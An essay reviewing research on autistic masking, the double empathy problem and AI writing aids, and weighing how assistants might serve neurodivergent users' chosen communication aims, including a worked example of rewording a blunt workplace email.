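Perry, Mandy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 223 autistic adults for *Understanding Camouflaging as a Response to Autism-Related Stigma* and found that those who perceived more stigma also masked more. The survey can't show that perceiving stigma causes people to mask, and masking a great deal might also make someone more alert to stigma.

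The conclusion about choice is harder to accept as it stands, because it rests on two different claims. The first is that some masking is automatic, and people don't choose what they do without noticing. The second is that people who mask deliberately do so because the alternatives are bad. Only the second applies to the employee who asks an assistant to soften an email, because she is masking deliberately. People often make real choices between bad options, such as taking a dull job to pay the rent. Her situation is a good reason to want a better workplace, but not obviously a reason for an assistant to turn her down. Pearson and Rose themselves allow that many people may see masking as part of a viable social strategy.

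### How people stop masking

Pearson and Rose describe unmasking as taking control of the mask, by choice and after a long process of reflection and time spent with other autistic people. In *Reclaiming selfhood* (2026), Hedlund, Unéus and colleagues studied how this happens by analysing interviews with 29 autistic adults in Sweden, 17 of whom also had ADHD. The interviewers asked about what makes a good autistic life, yet every participant talked about unmasking.

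People usually began by noticing that something had to change. Many were tense or exhausted, and some had found that masking hid their needs from those who could help. One participant, who had been close to suicide, sought help and was told only to call back when they felt worse. The participant thought this was because their voice doesn't usually sound unwell. People then worked out when and how they masked, which involved much more than facial expressions. Some forced themselves to answer quickly, pretended to understand or agreed to requests without considering whether they wanted to. They then dropped a few habits at a time, usually starting at home or wherever little was at stake, and dealt with the reactions. Hedlund and colleagues call the process circular because it starts again in each new setting.

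Participants described feeling freer, less anxious and more energetic afterwards. One woman asked at a café for a sandwich that was no longer available and explained that she was autistic and didn't like trying new things. The server offered to make one without asking questions. Others were told their interests were childish, felt ashamed of talking too much, or faced so many questions about their mood that they began to wonder whether they really were unhappy. Participants disagreed about how far to go. One warned against being a "bulldozer", while another insisted that nobody needs to adapt.

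The study can't show that unmasking improves wellbeing in general. Its participants had volunteered to talk about living well as autistic people, most were women, and there was no comparison group of people who kept masking. Hedlund and colleagues consider total unmasking unrealistic and unnecessary, and accept masking as an occasional tool, for instance in a job interview. They want social skills support to teach people to communicate their needs and stand up for themselves, but also to understand social norms.

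### When ChatGPT does the masking

An assistant can make masking almost effortless, and the posts about ChatGPT that Ma and colleagues studied give some idea of the consequences. Their search went back to January 2023 and found 6,013 posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filtered out about a third as irrelevant, such as news articles and speculation about other people, leaving the 3,984. As a check, two researchers independently coded a random sample of 162 posts and agreed closely. One researcher then went through the posts, removed the remaining second-hand stories and labelled passages that described a benefit or a risk. The rest of the team discussed the labels and settled disagreements, which resulted in 239 labels for benefits and 50 for risks.

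Eighty-six of the benefit labels concerned translation. Users liked having ChatGPT soften blunt drafts so they wouldn't sound aggressive. One used it to "humanize my words" and sound less like an AI. According to Ma and colleagues, many found that it protected their professional standing without the exhaustion of masking.

Sixteen of the risk labels concerned the loss of the user's own voice. The person who called the result the "ultimate masking" felt that algorithms were interacting with other people through them. Another warned that users were shielding themselves from personal growth. Ma and colleagues think that success makes the problem worse, because each well-received email strengthens the writer's belief that their natural voice is inadequate. This resembles the internalised oppression that Walker describes, except that users now learn the belief from their own successes.

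The figures 86 and 16 are counts of passages, not people, so they don't mean that five times as many users gained as lost. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the writers were autistic. The posts do show that the same help can feel like relief and like self-erasure, sometimes to the same person. They also reveal a gap in the case against coaching, which is whether masking harms people through the effort it takes or through the hiding itself. An assistant that rewrites an email may reduce harm from the effort, but it worsens harm from the hiding, because it makes hiding all day so easy. Ma and colleagues would prefer that an assistant keep the writer's directness and add a note saying that it signals honesty.

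### Opposition to AI in autism therapy

Some autistic people object to the software itself. A4A Ontario's *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) is a statement of 22 November by the board of the Canadian group Autistics for Autistics. Its main claim is that "people need people". The board says the group is the first autistic-led organisation to take a public stand against chatbots in autism therapy. It describes therapy in which children as young as three play with an AI toy while the therapist watches on monitors in another room, and says the only purpose is to save the centres' owners money.

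A4A Ontario's statement barely addresses conformity. The topic comes up only in a scornful remark about a toy that "teaches" a girl how to smile, and even there the board seems to object mostly to a machine doing the teaching. ASAN's objection to conformity and A4A's objection to AI can lead to opposite judgments. A human therapist who drilled the girl in smiling would provide the human contact A4A wants but break ASAN's rules. A4A would still object to a chatbot that taught only self-advocacy, even though that would satisfy ASAN on conformity. The statement therefore gives little guidance on whose norms an assistant should teach, and it deals with therapy and companionship, not with an adult's email to her manager.

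Other autistic people have found AI a relief from masking. In the posts that Ma and colleagues collected, one user liked not having to mask with ChatGPT, which wouldn't take offence at a matter-of-fact reply. Some of the people Hedlund and colleagues interviewed said that spending time with AI companions was one way they unmasked. A4A Ontario would probably call this the danger it has in mind, since its board admits that it is tempting to settle in with a device whose volume one can adjust.

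### The charge of paternalism

Someone who asks why her emails annoy people and gets a lecture on neurotypical privilege has reason to feel patronised, because the assistant has in effect decided that she is better off without the information. Some autistic people value learning the majority's ways. *Toward understanding and enhancing self-determination* cites earlier research in which autistic men felt that learning to act in neurotypical ways enhanced their autonomy, though the paper's own participants wanted to live in a society where they could unmask. Knowing the rules may also help people who don't plan to follow them. Some programmes in *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults* aimed to reduce anxiety by teaching dominant social norms.

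This is a strong objection to an assistant that doesn't explain social rules, but the movement's main texts don't recommend withholding them. ASAN supports neutral information about social situations, which people can use as they like, and doesn't object to job interview training. Sinclair counts neurotypical people's willingness to explain and coach among the benefits of their company. ASAN does oppose presenting the majority's way as the correct one. The difference can be a few words, as when an assistant gives information by saying "many managers read a one-line correction as a rebuke" rather than coaching the user with "you should be warmer."

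The distinction between information and instruction is less clear when a job is at stake, because even a neutrally worded list of what annoys managers then works as a set of instructions. The texts also disagree about whether an assistant should write a warmer version of an email for a user who has all the information and still asks for it. ASAN wants people to make the social decisions that make most sense to them, which suggests that the assistant should write it. On Walker's account, the wish for a warmer version may itself be a product of oppression. But even if it is, an autistic colleague who advises the employee to soften the email may be right about how the manager will react.

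### Who can afford to unmask

Someone on probation at work often can't risk an awkward reaction the way someone with a secure job and a patient partner can. Strangers can be a greater danger. Sinclair writes that people mistake missing eye contact or a flat expression for dishonesty or hostility, and sometimes think an autistic person is drunk, drugged or dangerous. Hedlund and colleagues cite a study of 111 autistic adults in which those who were more open about being autistic had lower psychological wellbeing, possibly because they met more discrimination. An assistant usually has very little information about the dangers a user faces, and she is the one who suffers if she follows its encouragement to be herself and loses her job.

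Critics also question whom the movement represents. Sinclair acknowledges that the early members who shaped Autism Network International were all highly verbal and comfortable with writing, and that their difficulties, though sometimes severe, didn't generally interfere with other people. ASAN insists that its principles cover non-speaking people and those with intellectual disabilities, but this doesn't show that all of those people would agree with them. Still, the movement does seem to reflect wider autistic opinion on the central issue. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* describes research in which autistic people endorsed "normalisation" as a goal much less than non-autistic relatives, friends and professionals did. Such research tends to reach articulate people most easily, so it only partly resolves the critics' concern.

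The case is least developed for ADHD. People with ADHD and other diagnoses adopted ideas about neurodiversity that began among autistic people, according to Psychiatric Times, and *A narrative review of stigma and masking in ADHD* found that only a few studies of masking and stigma have examined ADHD. Someone with ADHD who pretends to have followed a meeting is masking much as an autistic colleague might. But someone who hates interrupting her friends may want to stop for their sake as well as her own, and might find it odd to be told that she was suppressing her true self. Autistic-run communities also have rules that limit behavior for other people's sake. Sinclair says that Autism Network International's rules put protecting people's boundaries ahead of complete freedom of self-expression, and that people who struggle with impulse control may find some of them uncomfortably restrictive.

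## The case for asking both sides to adjust

An assistant can teach the employee to soften her emails or tell her that they are fine as they are, but neither changes how her manager behaves. People who want both sides to adjust think this neglects half of the problem. When she misses a hint such as "you might want to look at those figures again", she has misjudged what he meant, but he has also misjudged how she would read it. A lesson on hints might help her next time, but it won't stop him from confusing other people who take words literally.

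On this view, an assistant should tell the employee how her message probably sounded to her manager, and that he could have given her a plain instruction. If the manager asked for help, the assistant would tell him that a blunt sentence is often just a short way of passing on information.

The theory behind this is the double empathy problem, the idea that the misunderstanding is mutual. Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist and social psychologist, named it. According to *Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), a report on one of his lectures, he first used the phrase in a parents' group because he wanted parents to understand that communication is a two-way process.

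### Milton's argument

Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, argues that people create the meaning of a social situation between them as they go along. Psychologists, by contrast, often describe autistic people as unable to read the subtext of a situation, as if it were already there for everyone else to read. On Milton's account, if two people leave a meeting with different ideas of what happened, there may be no neutral standard that shows which of them failed.

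Psychologists credit neurotypical people with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. But Milton says that neurotypical people's guesses about autistic people are often wildly inaccurate. The guesses can also feel invasive, especially when the person guessing ignores any protest. For example, a manager might decide that the employee looks down on her colleagues, then treat her denial as more arrogance.

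Milton concludes that the breakdown comes from the interaction rather than from either person. It is a double problem because both people experience it. In principle it can happen between any two people, and it gets worse the more differently they perceive the world.

The consequences are unequal, however. A neurotypical person experiences such a breakdown as an unusual jolt, while for an autistic person it is an everyday and often traumatic event. The neurotypical person can also recover by deciding that the other person is abnormal, which restores their confidence in their own judgement but doesn't help the autistic person. For example, Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reports that Milton's 2026 lecture discussed research in which relatives blamed the autistic person for misunderstandings between them, while the autistic person considered both sides. Milton adds that many autistic people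 may understand neurotypical society better than neurotypical people understand them, because they need to in order to get by, while most neurotypical people have no personal need to understand autistic people.

Milton writes that autistic people often lack insight into neurotypical perceptions and culture, and he thinks the causes are partly biological. If he is right that neurotypical people also lack insight into autistic people, then coaching only the employee addresses half of the problem. She might learn to soften her corrections, but her manager would still give instructions as hints and still assume the next plain-spoken employee is arrogant. He might even conclude from her improvement that only she had been at fault.

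The opening step is the hardest to accept in full. Many conventions are settled before a meeting starts, even though people do create some meanings together. Most of the manager's staff know that "you might want to" is an instruction, so someone who doesn't recognize it has missed a real instruction, even if the convention is arbitrary. But Milton's main conclusion requires only that non-autistic people misread autistic people too, which researchers can test.

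### Stories passed along a chain

If the trouble lies in the mismatch, autistic people should communicate well with each other. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) tested this with a version of the game of telephone. They divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two groups. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear, with 30 details, and each person retold it to the next. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

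People in the autistic chains passed on 13.0 details on average and people in the non-autistic chains 12.4, a difference that could easily be chance. In the mixed chains the average was only 8.9. Participants also rated their rapport with their neighbours in the chain, by how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward the exchange had been. Rapport was clearly better in the non-autistic chains than in the mixed ones. There was moderate evidence that it was also better in the autistic chains when people rated the person who had told them the story, but no such evidence when they rated the person they had told it to.

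The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people are simply poor communicators, because chains of eight autistic people should then have lost the most detail. But the experiment was smaller than its number of participants suggests, because there were only nine chains and each person's score depended on everyone earlier in the chain. Nobody can pass on a detail they never heard.

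Crompton and colleagues also say that the mixed chains lost details faster, but in their own fitted lines the mixed chains' gap behind the non-autistic ones shrank from about five and a half details at the first person to about one and a half at the eighth. Much of the gap arose at the first retelling, when a non-autistic person told the story to an autistic listener in all three mixed chains. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story to be helpful. That would fit Milton's theory rather well, but so few people could also just have had poor memories. When the researchers allowed for the poor start, the mixed chains still kept a smaller share of what the first person had passed on, at 52% against 59% and 64% in the other two types of chain.

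Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger version, reported in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, arranged in chains of six. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, which stops anyone from changing the predictions to suit the results. Each chain passed on a new story and a factual text. About a third of the participants did not know whether the others in their chain were autistic.

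The autistic chains again did about as well as the non-autistic ones overall, although they lost details of the story slightly faster. The mixed chains did just as well, contrary to the main prediction. For the story, the data were about eight times more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did. For the factual text, they were 125 times more likely.

The rapport result was only partly replicated. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story rated rapport about 36 points lower in mixed chains, and 33 points lower in autistic chains, than in non-autistic chains. Among listeners, the gaps were 22 and 21 points, though the 21-point gap could have been due to chance. Rapport was therefore highest among non-autistic people, and about the same in autistic chains as in mixed ones. Crompton and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that people preferred learning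 from someone of the same neurotype. Edinburgh Neuroscience's public summary, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), lists autistic people's preference for learning from each other among the findings but leaves out the failed prediction about the mixed chains.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that their new participants were more varied, so differences of age, gender or ethnicity may have hidden the effect of neurotype. They also suggest that because the new participants were younger, the autistic ones may have masked more. Masking could have made the mixed chains run more smoothly while causing strain that the experiment didn't measure. The researchers did not use a masking questionnaire, so this second explanation is a guess.

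A related experiment also found no disadvantage for mixed chains. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, had 310 adults show each other how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The sites and average ages almost exactly match those of the larger story experiment, so the participants were apparently the same people, and the result is not independent confirmation.

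The 2025 experiment deserves more weight than the first because it was much larger and drew more varied participants from three sites instead of one. It leaves little reason to think that autistic and non-autistic people generally fail to pass on facts to each other. But the employee and her manager have a different problem. He understood her when she said the figures were wrong but misread why she said it like that, and retelling a story about a bear hardly tests this kind of misunderstanding.

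### How non-autistic people judge autistic people

Research on how people judge others' character and feelings is more relevant to the manager's mistake. Studies reviewed by Crompton and colleagues found that non-autistic people have trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. In one study, non-autistic people reported having helped an autistic partner when the record showed no sign of it.

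The best-known study of first impressions, by Noah Sasson and colleagues, dates from 2017. Umwelt's *the double empathy problem* reports that neurotypical participants watched brief video clips and within seconds rated autistic people as less likeable and less desirable company. The bias disappeared when participants read the same words as text, which suggests that they were reacting to voice, face and posture rather than to what the autistic speakers said. Umwelt is an anonymous website and gives no figures, so its account doesn't show how large the bias was.

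If so, an assistant that rewrites sentences can do little about much of the problem, since it can't change how someone's face looks in a meeting. Many of the people who ask ChatGPT for help are worried about emails, though autistic people might be expected to come across better in writing, where readers can't see their face or hear their voice. But a written complaint about a spreadsheet differs from a transcript of someone speaking, and readers may well supply a tone of their own.

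People watching a conversation may judge an autistic speaker more harshly than the person talking to them does. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) asked 102 non-autistic adults to rate interactions between autistic, non-autistic and mixed pairs. The observers rated autistic participants more negatively than the participants' conversation partners had, and were less interested in getting to know them. They also underestimated how favourably autistic participants had rated their partners for trust and intelligence. The partners might only have been polite to someone they had just met. But if the difference is real, a manager who has overheard the employee a few times might change his mind about her after talking to her.

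Autistic people misjudge some things as well. According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Sasson's research suggests that they tend to overestimate how favourably others see them. The employee may not have known that anyone minded her emails, and if an assistant told her only about her manager's failings, the next complaint would surprise her just as much. However, *When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study in which autistic participants understood other people's emotions as well as non-autistic participants did, on a test based on real-life emotional stories. If that result also holds for ordinary conversation, the misunderstanding may be less evenly shared than the term "double empathy problem" implies.

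### The critics and their opponents

The main theoretical criticism comes from Livingston, Hargitai and Shah, who argue in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that the theory has a weak derivation chain, the series of steps that should lead from a clear concept to a measure, then a prediction and finally evidence. If the concept is vague, nobody can say which results would count against the theory. They think researchers have confused double empathy with many other things, and they advise against using it in clinics and other applied settings until the research improves.

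In their article for The Conversation, the critics argue that the theory confuses empathy, which means feeling what another person feels, with mentalising, the separate ability to work out what someone thinks. They say many studies of double empathy don't measure empathy, while others rely on people's own reports of how an interaction went or weren't designed to test the theory. They also argue that researchers have paid little attention to other differences between people, such as gender, and that sharing an identity with someone doesn't reliably bring more empathy for them.

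In their story chains, Crompton and colleagues measured how many details people remembered and how pleasant they found the exchange. Someone could score well on both without any idea of what the other person was feeling, so the chains test a theory about empathy only indirectly, whatever the results.

*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics hold the hypothesis to a stricter standard than the older theory that autistic people lack empathy. The older theory is just as vague, since a review of autism research found 31 different conceptions of empathy. It also has measurement problems. Researchers who treat eye contact as a sign of interest in another person will conclude that autistic people are less interested, whatever those people feel. Some empathy questionnaires may measure autism rather than empathy.

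This is a good reply to anyone who would go back to the deficit theory, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for double empathy. Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that autistic people's own accounts, such as descriptions of conversation flowing easily with other autistic people, count as evidence, and that empathy may be too complex to reduce to numbers. They add that if the evidence for the two theories is equally weak, researchers should prefer the one that does less harm, because the belief that autistic people lack empathy has dehumanised them and helped to justify harsh treatments. That harm is a reason to be careful about calling someone unempathetic, but it isn't evidence that the manager has misread the employee.

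In a lecture reported by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton said that the idea came from sociological theory rather than psychological science, and he agreed that it needs more refining.

The theory's critics and defenders also disagree about what it predicts for two autistic people. *All the workplace is a stage* (Reed and Vogus, 2026) cites a reply to the critics by Kilgallon, Milton and others, who say the theory never predicted that any two autistic people would automatically get on. Reed and Vogus suggest why autistic colleagues might misread each other at work, using an example from Reed's own experience. She and another autistic analyst met to find out why a dashboard didn't match the company's results. Reed began with small talk, as she had learned to do in meetings. Her colleague, who was under pressure and perhaps afraid of saying something wrong, gave one-word answers and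 went straight to the data. She thought he was being dismissive, and he may have thought her questions were accusations.

On their account, both were performing for a neurotypical workplace, but in different ways. Bollen and van Grunsven similarly argue that autistic people grow up learning the majority's norms and bring those norms along when they meet each other. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If smooth conversations between autistic people support the theory, and awkward ones only show how strong neurotypical norms are, no result can count against it. Reed and Vogus partly guard against this by saying that their explanation should not be the main one where there is little pressure to appear neurotypical. They also say it still needs testing.

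### Three claims that need separate support

Much of the confusion comes from treating the double empathy problem as a single claim. That both parties share responsibility for communication doesn't imply that autistic people communicate more easily with each other, or vice versa. Mindwise's *The double empathy problem gives autistic people a voice* moves from the first claim to the second within a few lines, connecting them with "as a result".

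The claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people has the best support. It rests on several kinds of study, including tests of facial expressions, judgements of character and first impressions. Bollen and van Grunsven note that even Livingston and colleagues accept it. The claim also bears most directly on the employee's case, because it means her manager's impression of her is weak evidence of what she intended.

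The evidence that autistic people understand each other better is mixed. Many say they feel more comfortable with other autistic people, but that doesn't show they understand each other better, and the larger story experiment found no advantage for autistic chains over mixed ones in information or rapport. Communication styles do seem to differ. *Communication in Autistic Adults* cites research on eye contact and on small signals such as nodding or saying "mm-hm" while someone talks. Non-autistic pairs tended to have better rapport when they did more of these things, and autistic pairs when they did less. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* reports differences in timing but also wide variation between pairs, and describes conversations between autistic people as much less well studied than mixed ones. An assistant therefore shouldn't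 assume that an autistic user will find other autistic people easy to understand.

The claim that both sides should share in adjusting is a moral one, so experiments alone can't establish it. Someone could accept that the manager and the employee misread each other equally and still think the employee should adapt, because it is easier for one person to learn the customs of forty colleagues than for forty colleagues to learn hers. The case for shared effort also needs a premise about fairness. That premise might be that the burden shouldn't always fall on the same people, that whoever can adjust most easily should do so, or that those with more power over the outcome owe more care.

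All three premises support asking the manager to adjust. He writes her appraisal, and she already adjusts to everyone all day. He can also replace a hint with an instruction in a few seconds, and plain instructions would help new staff and people working in a second language too. It may therefore be fair for him to make more than half of the effort on some points, and for her to make more on others. For instance, she can easily add a line to an email saying that she means no criticism, which he can't know unless she tells him.

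The moral claim could hold even if the psychological theory were wrong. People can ask for a ramp without showing that architects misunderstand wheelchair users. Similarly, even if the employee were the only one who misread people, her manager might still owe her clear instructions, simply because giving them would take him little effort and help her a lot.

### ADHD

All the experiments described here grouped people by whether they were autistic, so they can't show whether people with ADHD and neurotypical people misread each other in the same way. Reed and Vogus expect misunderstandings between people with different kinds of neurodivergence, such as autism and ADHD, to resemble those between autistic and non-autistic people, but they offer this as an idea for future research. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* also treats the evidence as mainly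 about autism and advises caution in applying it more widely. For example, some neurodivergent people may need more immediacy, stimulation or feedback from others rather than less.

Part of the idea probably carries over to ADHD. A friend who takes lateness or losing track of a conversation as a sign of indifference has misread someone with ADHD, and an explanation could correct that. But the friend would still have spent half an hour waiting. Many complaints about ADHD concern what the person did as well as what it seemed to mean, and for those, mutual understanding solves only part of the problem.

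### Tools for each side

Researchers have built several tools around the idea that communication depends on both people, though most existing help still goes to the autistic person. An example is TwIPS (Haroon and Dogar, 2024), a texting app that ran on GPT-4 and had three functions. "Interpret" explains the tone of an incoming message and any sarcasm, figures of speech or emojis in it. "Preview" predicts how the recipient is likely to react to a draft. If the draft seems blunt, "Suggest" offers a softer version, but the user can send the original by pressing the button again.

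Eight autistic people aged 18 to 44 tried TwIPS in a laboratory, using a scripted conversation and a simulated one. Seven wanted to keep all three functions in their everyday chat apps. On a seven-point scale of how much they wanted to keep using each one, "Interpret" averaged 6.25, "Preview" 5.88 and "Suggest" 5.13. With eight people, the order could be due to chance, but it suggests that they valued explanations at least as much as rewriting. Haroon and Dogar measured participants' opinions of the app, not whether it reduced misunderstandings. Although Haroon and Dogar describe communication as a shared effort, TwIPS still has the autistic person interpret other people's messages and soften their own.

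Haroon, Dogar and other colleagues then turned to neurotypical users with *NeuroBridge*, in which the user chats with an AI character who is direct and takes words literally. For each message the user types, the system offers three versions that differ in clarity or tone. If the user picks an ambiguous one, such as a request worded as a question about what is possible, the character asks what it means. The system then explains how the two interpreted it differently and recommends a clearer version. Other scenarios involve figures of speech, emojis and bluntness. In the bluntness scenario, the character says something direct, and two of the three possible replies treat it as rude. A user who picks one of those learns that the character didn't mean to be rude, which is very close to what the employee's manager needs to learn. An advisory board of autistic people checked the scenarios and commented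 on the design throughout.

Twelve neurotypical people aged 18 to 34, recruited at a university, tried NeuroBridge. It improved their understanding of how autistic people may interpret language, and afterwards all of them described autism as a social difference that other people need to understand. Some felt lectured by the feedback and became defensive, and a manager might react the same way. Most believed the portrayal of autism was accurate, which the researchers considered a danger because people might accept a false portrayal just as readily. The study examined participants' understanding and opinions, but not their conversations with autistic people.

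In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked 30 neurotypical adults to talk to Alex, a simulated autistic partner whose Friday pizza night is ruined when the user comes home with strong-smelling Thai food. Half the participants, the comparison group, had only the conversation. The other half also saw a bar showing Alex's stress, an explanation of what Alex might be feeling whenever the stress jumped, and advice on what to say next.

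The main measure was how strongly people agreed, on a scale of 1 to 7, with two statements: that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules, and that people with good intentions don't really need to change how they communicate. Agreement fell by 0.63 points among people who had the extra help and rose by 0.30 among those who didn't. People with the help also finished in fewer turns (a median of 8, compared with 11), but Alex ended up about equally stressed in both groups.

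The rise in the comparison group is the more interesting result, if it holds up. It suggests that a difficult conversation without any explanation can make people more inclined to blame the autistic person, as Milton would expect. But the study was small, and it measured attitudes to two statements straight after a session that had shown half the participants what to think. The results also can't directly support double empathy theory, although Tang and colleagues say they do, because Alex was a program running on GPT-4o-mini, with fixed rules for how much each kind of message raised or lowered the stress bar. People who calmed Alex had learned what the designers believed about autistic people. Tang and colleagues say that future versions need autistic collaborators so that the explanations reflect real experience.

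None of these studies shows that the tool improved a real conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic person. But NeuroBridge and NeuroWise show that an AI system can make the case to neurotypical people that they should adjust, and that at least some of them will listen.

### What employers already owe

At work, the law has partly settled the moral question of whether both sides should adjust. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker's known disability, unless this would cause undue hardship. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers of any size to make reasonable adjustments when one of their practices puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, if they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability. Northern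 Ireland has a similar duty under an older law. Autism and ADHD often count as disabilities under these laws, depending on how much they affect the person's life.

A reasonable adjustment for the employee might be written instructions, an agenda before each meeting, or feedback on exactly which sentence caused offence. Neither country's law gives her a general right to be rude, and employers can usually still enforce standards of conduct that the job requires. The duty applies because she is at a disadvantage, whether or not her manager has misunderstood her, so it doesn't depend on the double empathy problem.

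The law helps least when employees are afraid to disclose a disability, because an employer generally has to know about it before the duty applies. Many neurodivergent employees worry that telling anyone will count against them. The larger story experiment offers some encouragement, since rapport was somewhat higher when people knew whether their partners were autistic, although the difference was clear only for listeners. But those participants had volunteered for a study of autism and had no power over each other's careers. An assistant can tell the employee that she may be entitled to adjustments and help her word a request, but it can't promise that her manager will take it well. The duty also doesn't extend beyond work, so it doesn't help someone whose friends find her texts cold.

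### Hearing from only one side

The greatest practical difficulty is that an assistant usually hears from only one of the two people. It has the employee's account of what her manager said, but no information about what he saw, how she sounded or whether colleagues had already complained. If it tells her that he misread a perfectly good email, it may be right, or it may be telling her what she wants to hear. It would do better to offer a few possible explanations and suggest that she ask him for an example, since only he knows what he objected to.

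The Understood.org survey found that most neurotypical employees use AI tools at work too. If this manager asks for help with a warning about an abrasive member of staff, the assistant can ask what she wrote, point out that she may have meant it as plain information, and help him say exactly what he wants her to do differently. The assistant doesn't need to guess at a diagnosis, and it shouldn't, because clear feedback is useful to anyone.

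But he may never ask the assistant, and then it can reach him only through her. If she wants him to be more direct, she has to word one more message carefully, to the person who has just complained about her tone.

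## The case for letting the user set the aim

Instead of writing to her manager about his hints, the employee might prefer to change her emails, keep them as they are and put up with the complaints, or look for another job. People who would let the user set the aim think an assistant shouldn't make this choice for her. It should find out what she wants to achieve, help her do it, and tell her what problems that is likely to cause.

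### The argument from autonomy

Autonomy means having authority over decisions about your own life, and how to come across to other people seems to be one of them. The employee has to live with the result, and she knows things the assistant doesn't, such as how much she has saved, how her company treats people who say they are autistic, and how tired she is by Friday.

Her aim may also change with the setting. She may want to pass as neurotypical in a forty-minute job interview, make herself understood to a manager over several years, and not think about her tone among friends. An assistant with one fixed policy will fail her in at least one of these settings. If it always softens her wording, it will pad out a text to a friend who likes her plainness, and if it always defends her natural style, it may not tell her before the interview that employers who ask "What is your greatest weakness?"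 don't expect a fully frank answer.

One of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to state their objective, such as understanding themselves better or getting on more effectively among neurotypical people. The same question about a quarrel could need a different answer depending on the objective.

The assistant can let the user set the aim without being neutral about facts. If she asks whether an email sounds rude and most of her colleagues would think so, it should tell her, then let her decide what to send.

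### One email, worked through

Suppose a neurodivergent user pastes in a draft email to a colleague: "Row 14 is wrong. You used last quarter's exchange rate. Fix it before Thursday." She adds that her manager has called her abrasive, and asks whether it is all right to send.

The assistant should first look for an aim she has already given. If she had written "make this warmer", it could do so, and if she had written "check the spelling", it could leave her tone alone. She has mentioned the complaint, so she presumably wants to avoid another one, but she hasn't said how much she is willing to change her style.

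The assistant then has to decide whether to ask the user about her aim. A question is worth her time when different aims would lead to very different answers and a wrong guess would be hard to undo, as with a resignation letter or an email telling her manager that she is autistic. It isn't worth her time for a note about a spreadsheet, because she will read the new draft before she sends it. The autistic workers in Jang and colleagues' study liked getting an answer straight away, so the assistant should probably just offer her a choice of versions of the note.

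| Version | Wording | What it is likely to signal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Row 14 uses last quarter's exchange rate. Please correct it before Thursday." | There is a definite error and a definite deadline | A colleague who already finds her abrasive may hear annoyance |
| Literal, with a reason | The same, plus "The client gets the report that afternoon." | The deadline comes from the client | The colleague may still dislike getting an instruction |
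| Softened | "Thanks for putting this together. I think row 14 may be using last quarter's exchange rate. Could you take a look before Thursday?" | She is friendly and allows that she could be mistaken | The colleague may think that she is unsure, or that the deadline is flexible |

Even the literal version differs a little from her draft. It drops "you used" and "fix it", which address the colleague directly, and adds only a "please". The assistant should mention these changes.

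If the assistant called the softened version "more professional," it would teach her little and imply that her own was unprofessional. It would be more useful to tell her that "I think" and "may" make a definite error sound like a possible one, which many people take as courtesy and some take as doubt. She could then use that in the next email without help. But the assistant has never met her colleague and can only guess how they will read the email, and she may know that they hate padding.

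The assistant can tell her in one sentence that the softened version will probably draw fewer complaints, but that if writing that way all day wears her out, she could keep it for the people who have objected. Once she has picked a version, the assistant can offer to remember her choice for emails to this colleague, but it shouldn't assume she also wants her texts to her sister softened.

### Five conditions of consent

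An assistant can serve a user's aims better if it knows more about her, including perhaps that she is autistic or has ADHD. Im and colleagues (2021) proposed affirmative consent as a standard for designing online interactions. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) describes this as requiring someone to ask for, and earn, another person's enthusiastic approval before interacting with them. Such consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. Wohn and colleagues apply these five conditions to people who tell an assistant that they are autistic.

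Disclosure is voluntary if the assistant uses only what she has chosen to tell it and doesn't press her for more. Wohn and colleagues expect this to become harder to guarantee as assistants connect to more outside data and can infer things users never mentioned. Disclosure is informed if she knows how the company will store and use what she says, and how her disclosure will change the advice she gets. Nobody can easily explain that change to her, because these models are so opaque. Disclosure is revertible if she can take it back, ideally by excluding one message or chat from the assistant's memory without deleting her record of it.

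Wohn and colleagues use "specific" to mean that she describes the traits that matter instead of just giving a label. "I take hints literally, so tell me exactly what to change" is more useful to an assistant than "I'm autistic", and doesn't reveal a diagnosis. The word has a different meaning in data protection law. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) matches the same condition to a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes. She might, for example, let an assistant use her diagnosis to explain her manager's hints but not to shape its advice about dating.

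Either sense conflicts with the last condition, that consent should take little effort. More detail about her traits means more questions, and separate permission for each purpose means more boxes to tick. Wohn and colleagues point to two features that ChatGPT and Gemini already have. A written profile lets her be precise but takes work, while personalisation from her past chats takes hardly any work but gives her less control. They say designers will have to balance the two conditions, but don't suggest how much of one to give up for the other. An assistant could perhaps draft the profile from her past chats and let her correct it, since correcting is easier than writing. But the draft might include guesses about things she never volunteered, which is a problem for the first condition.

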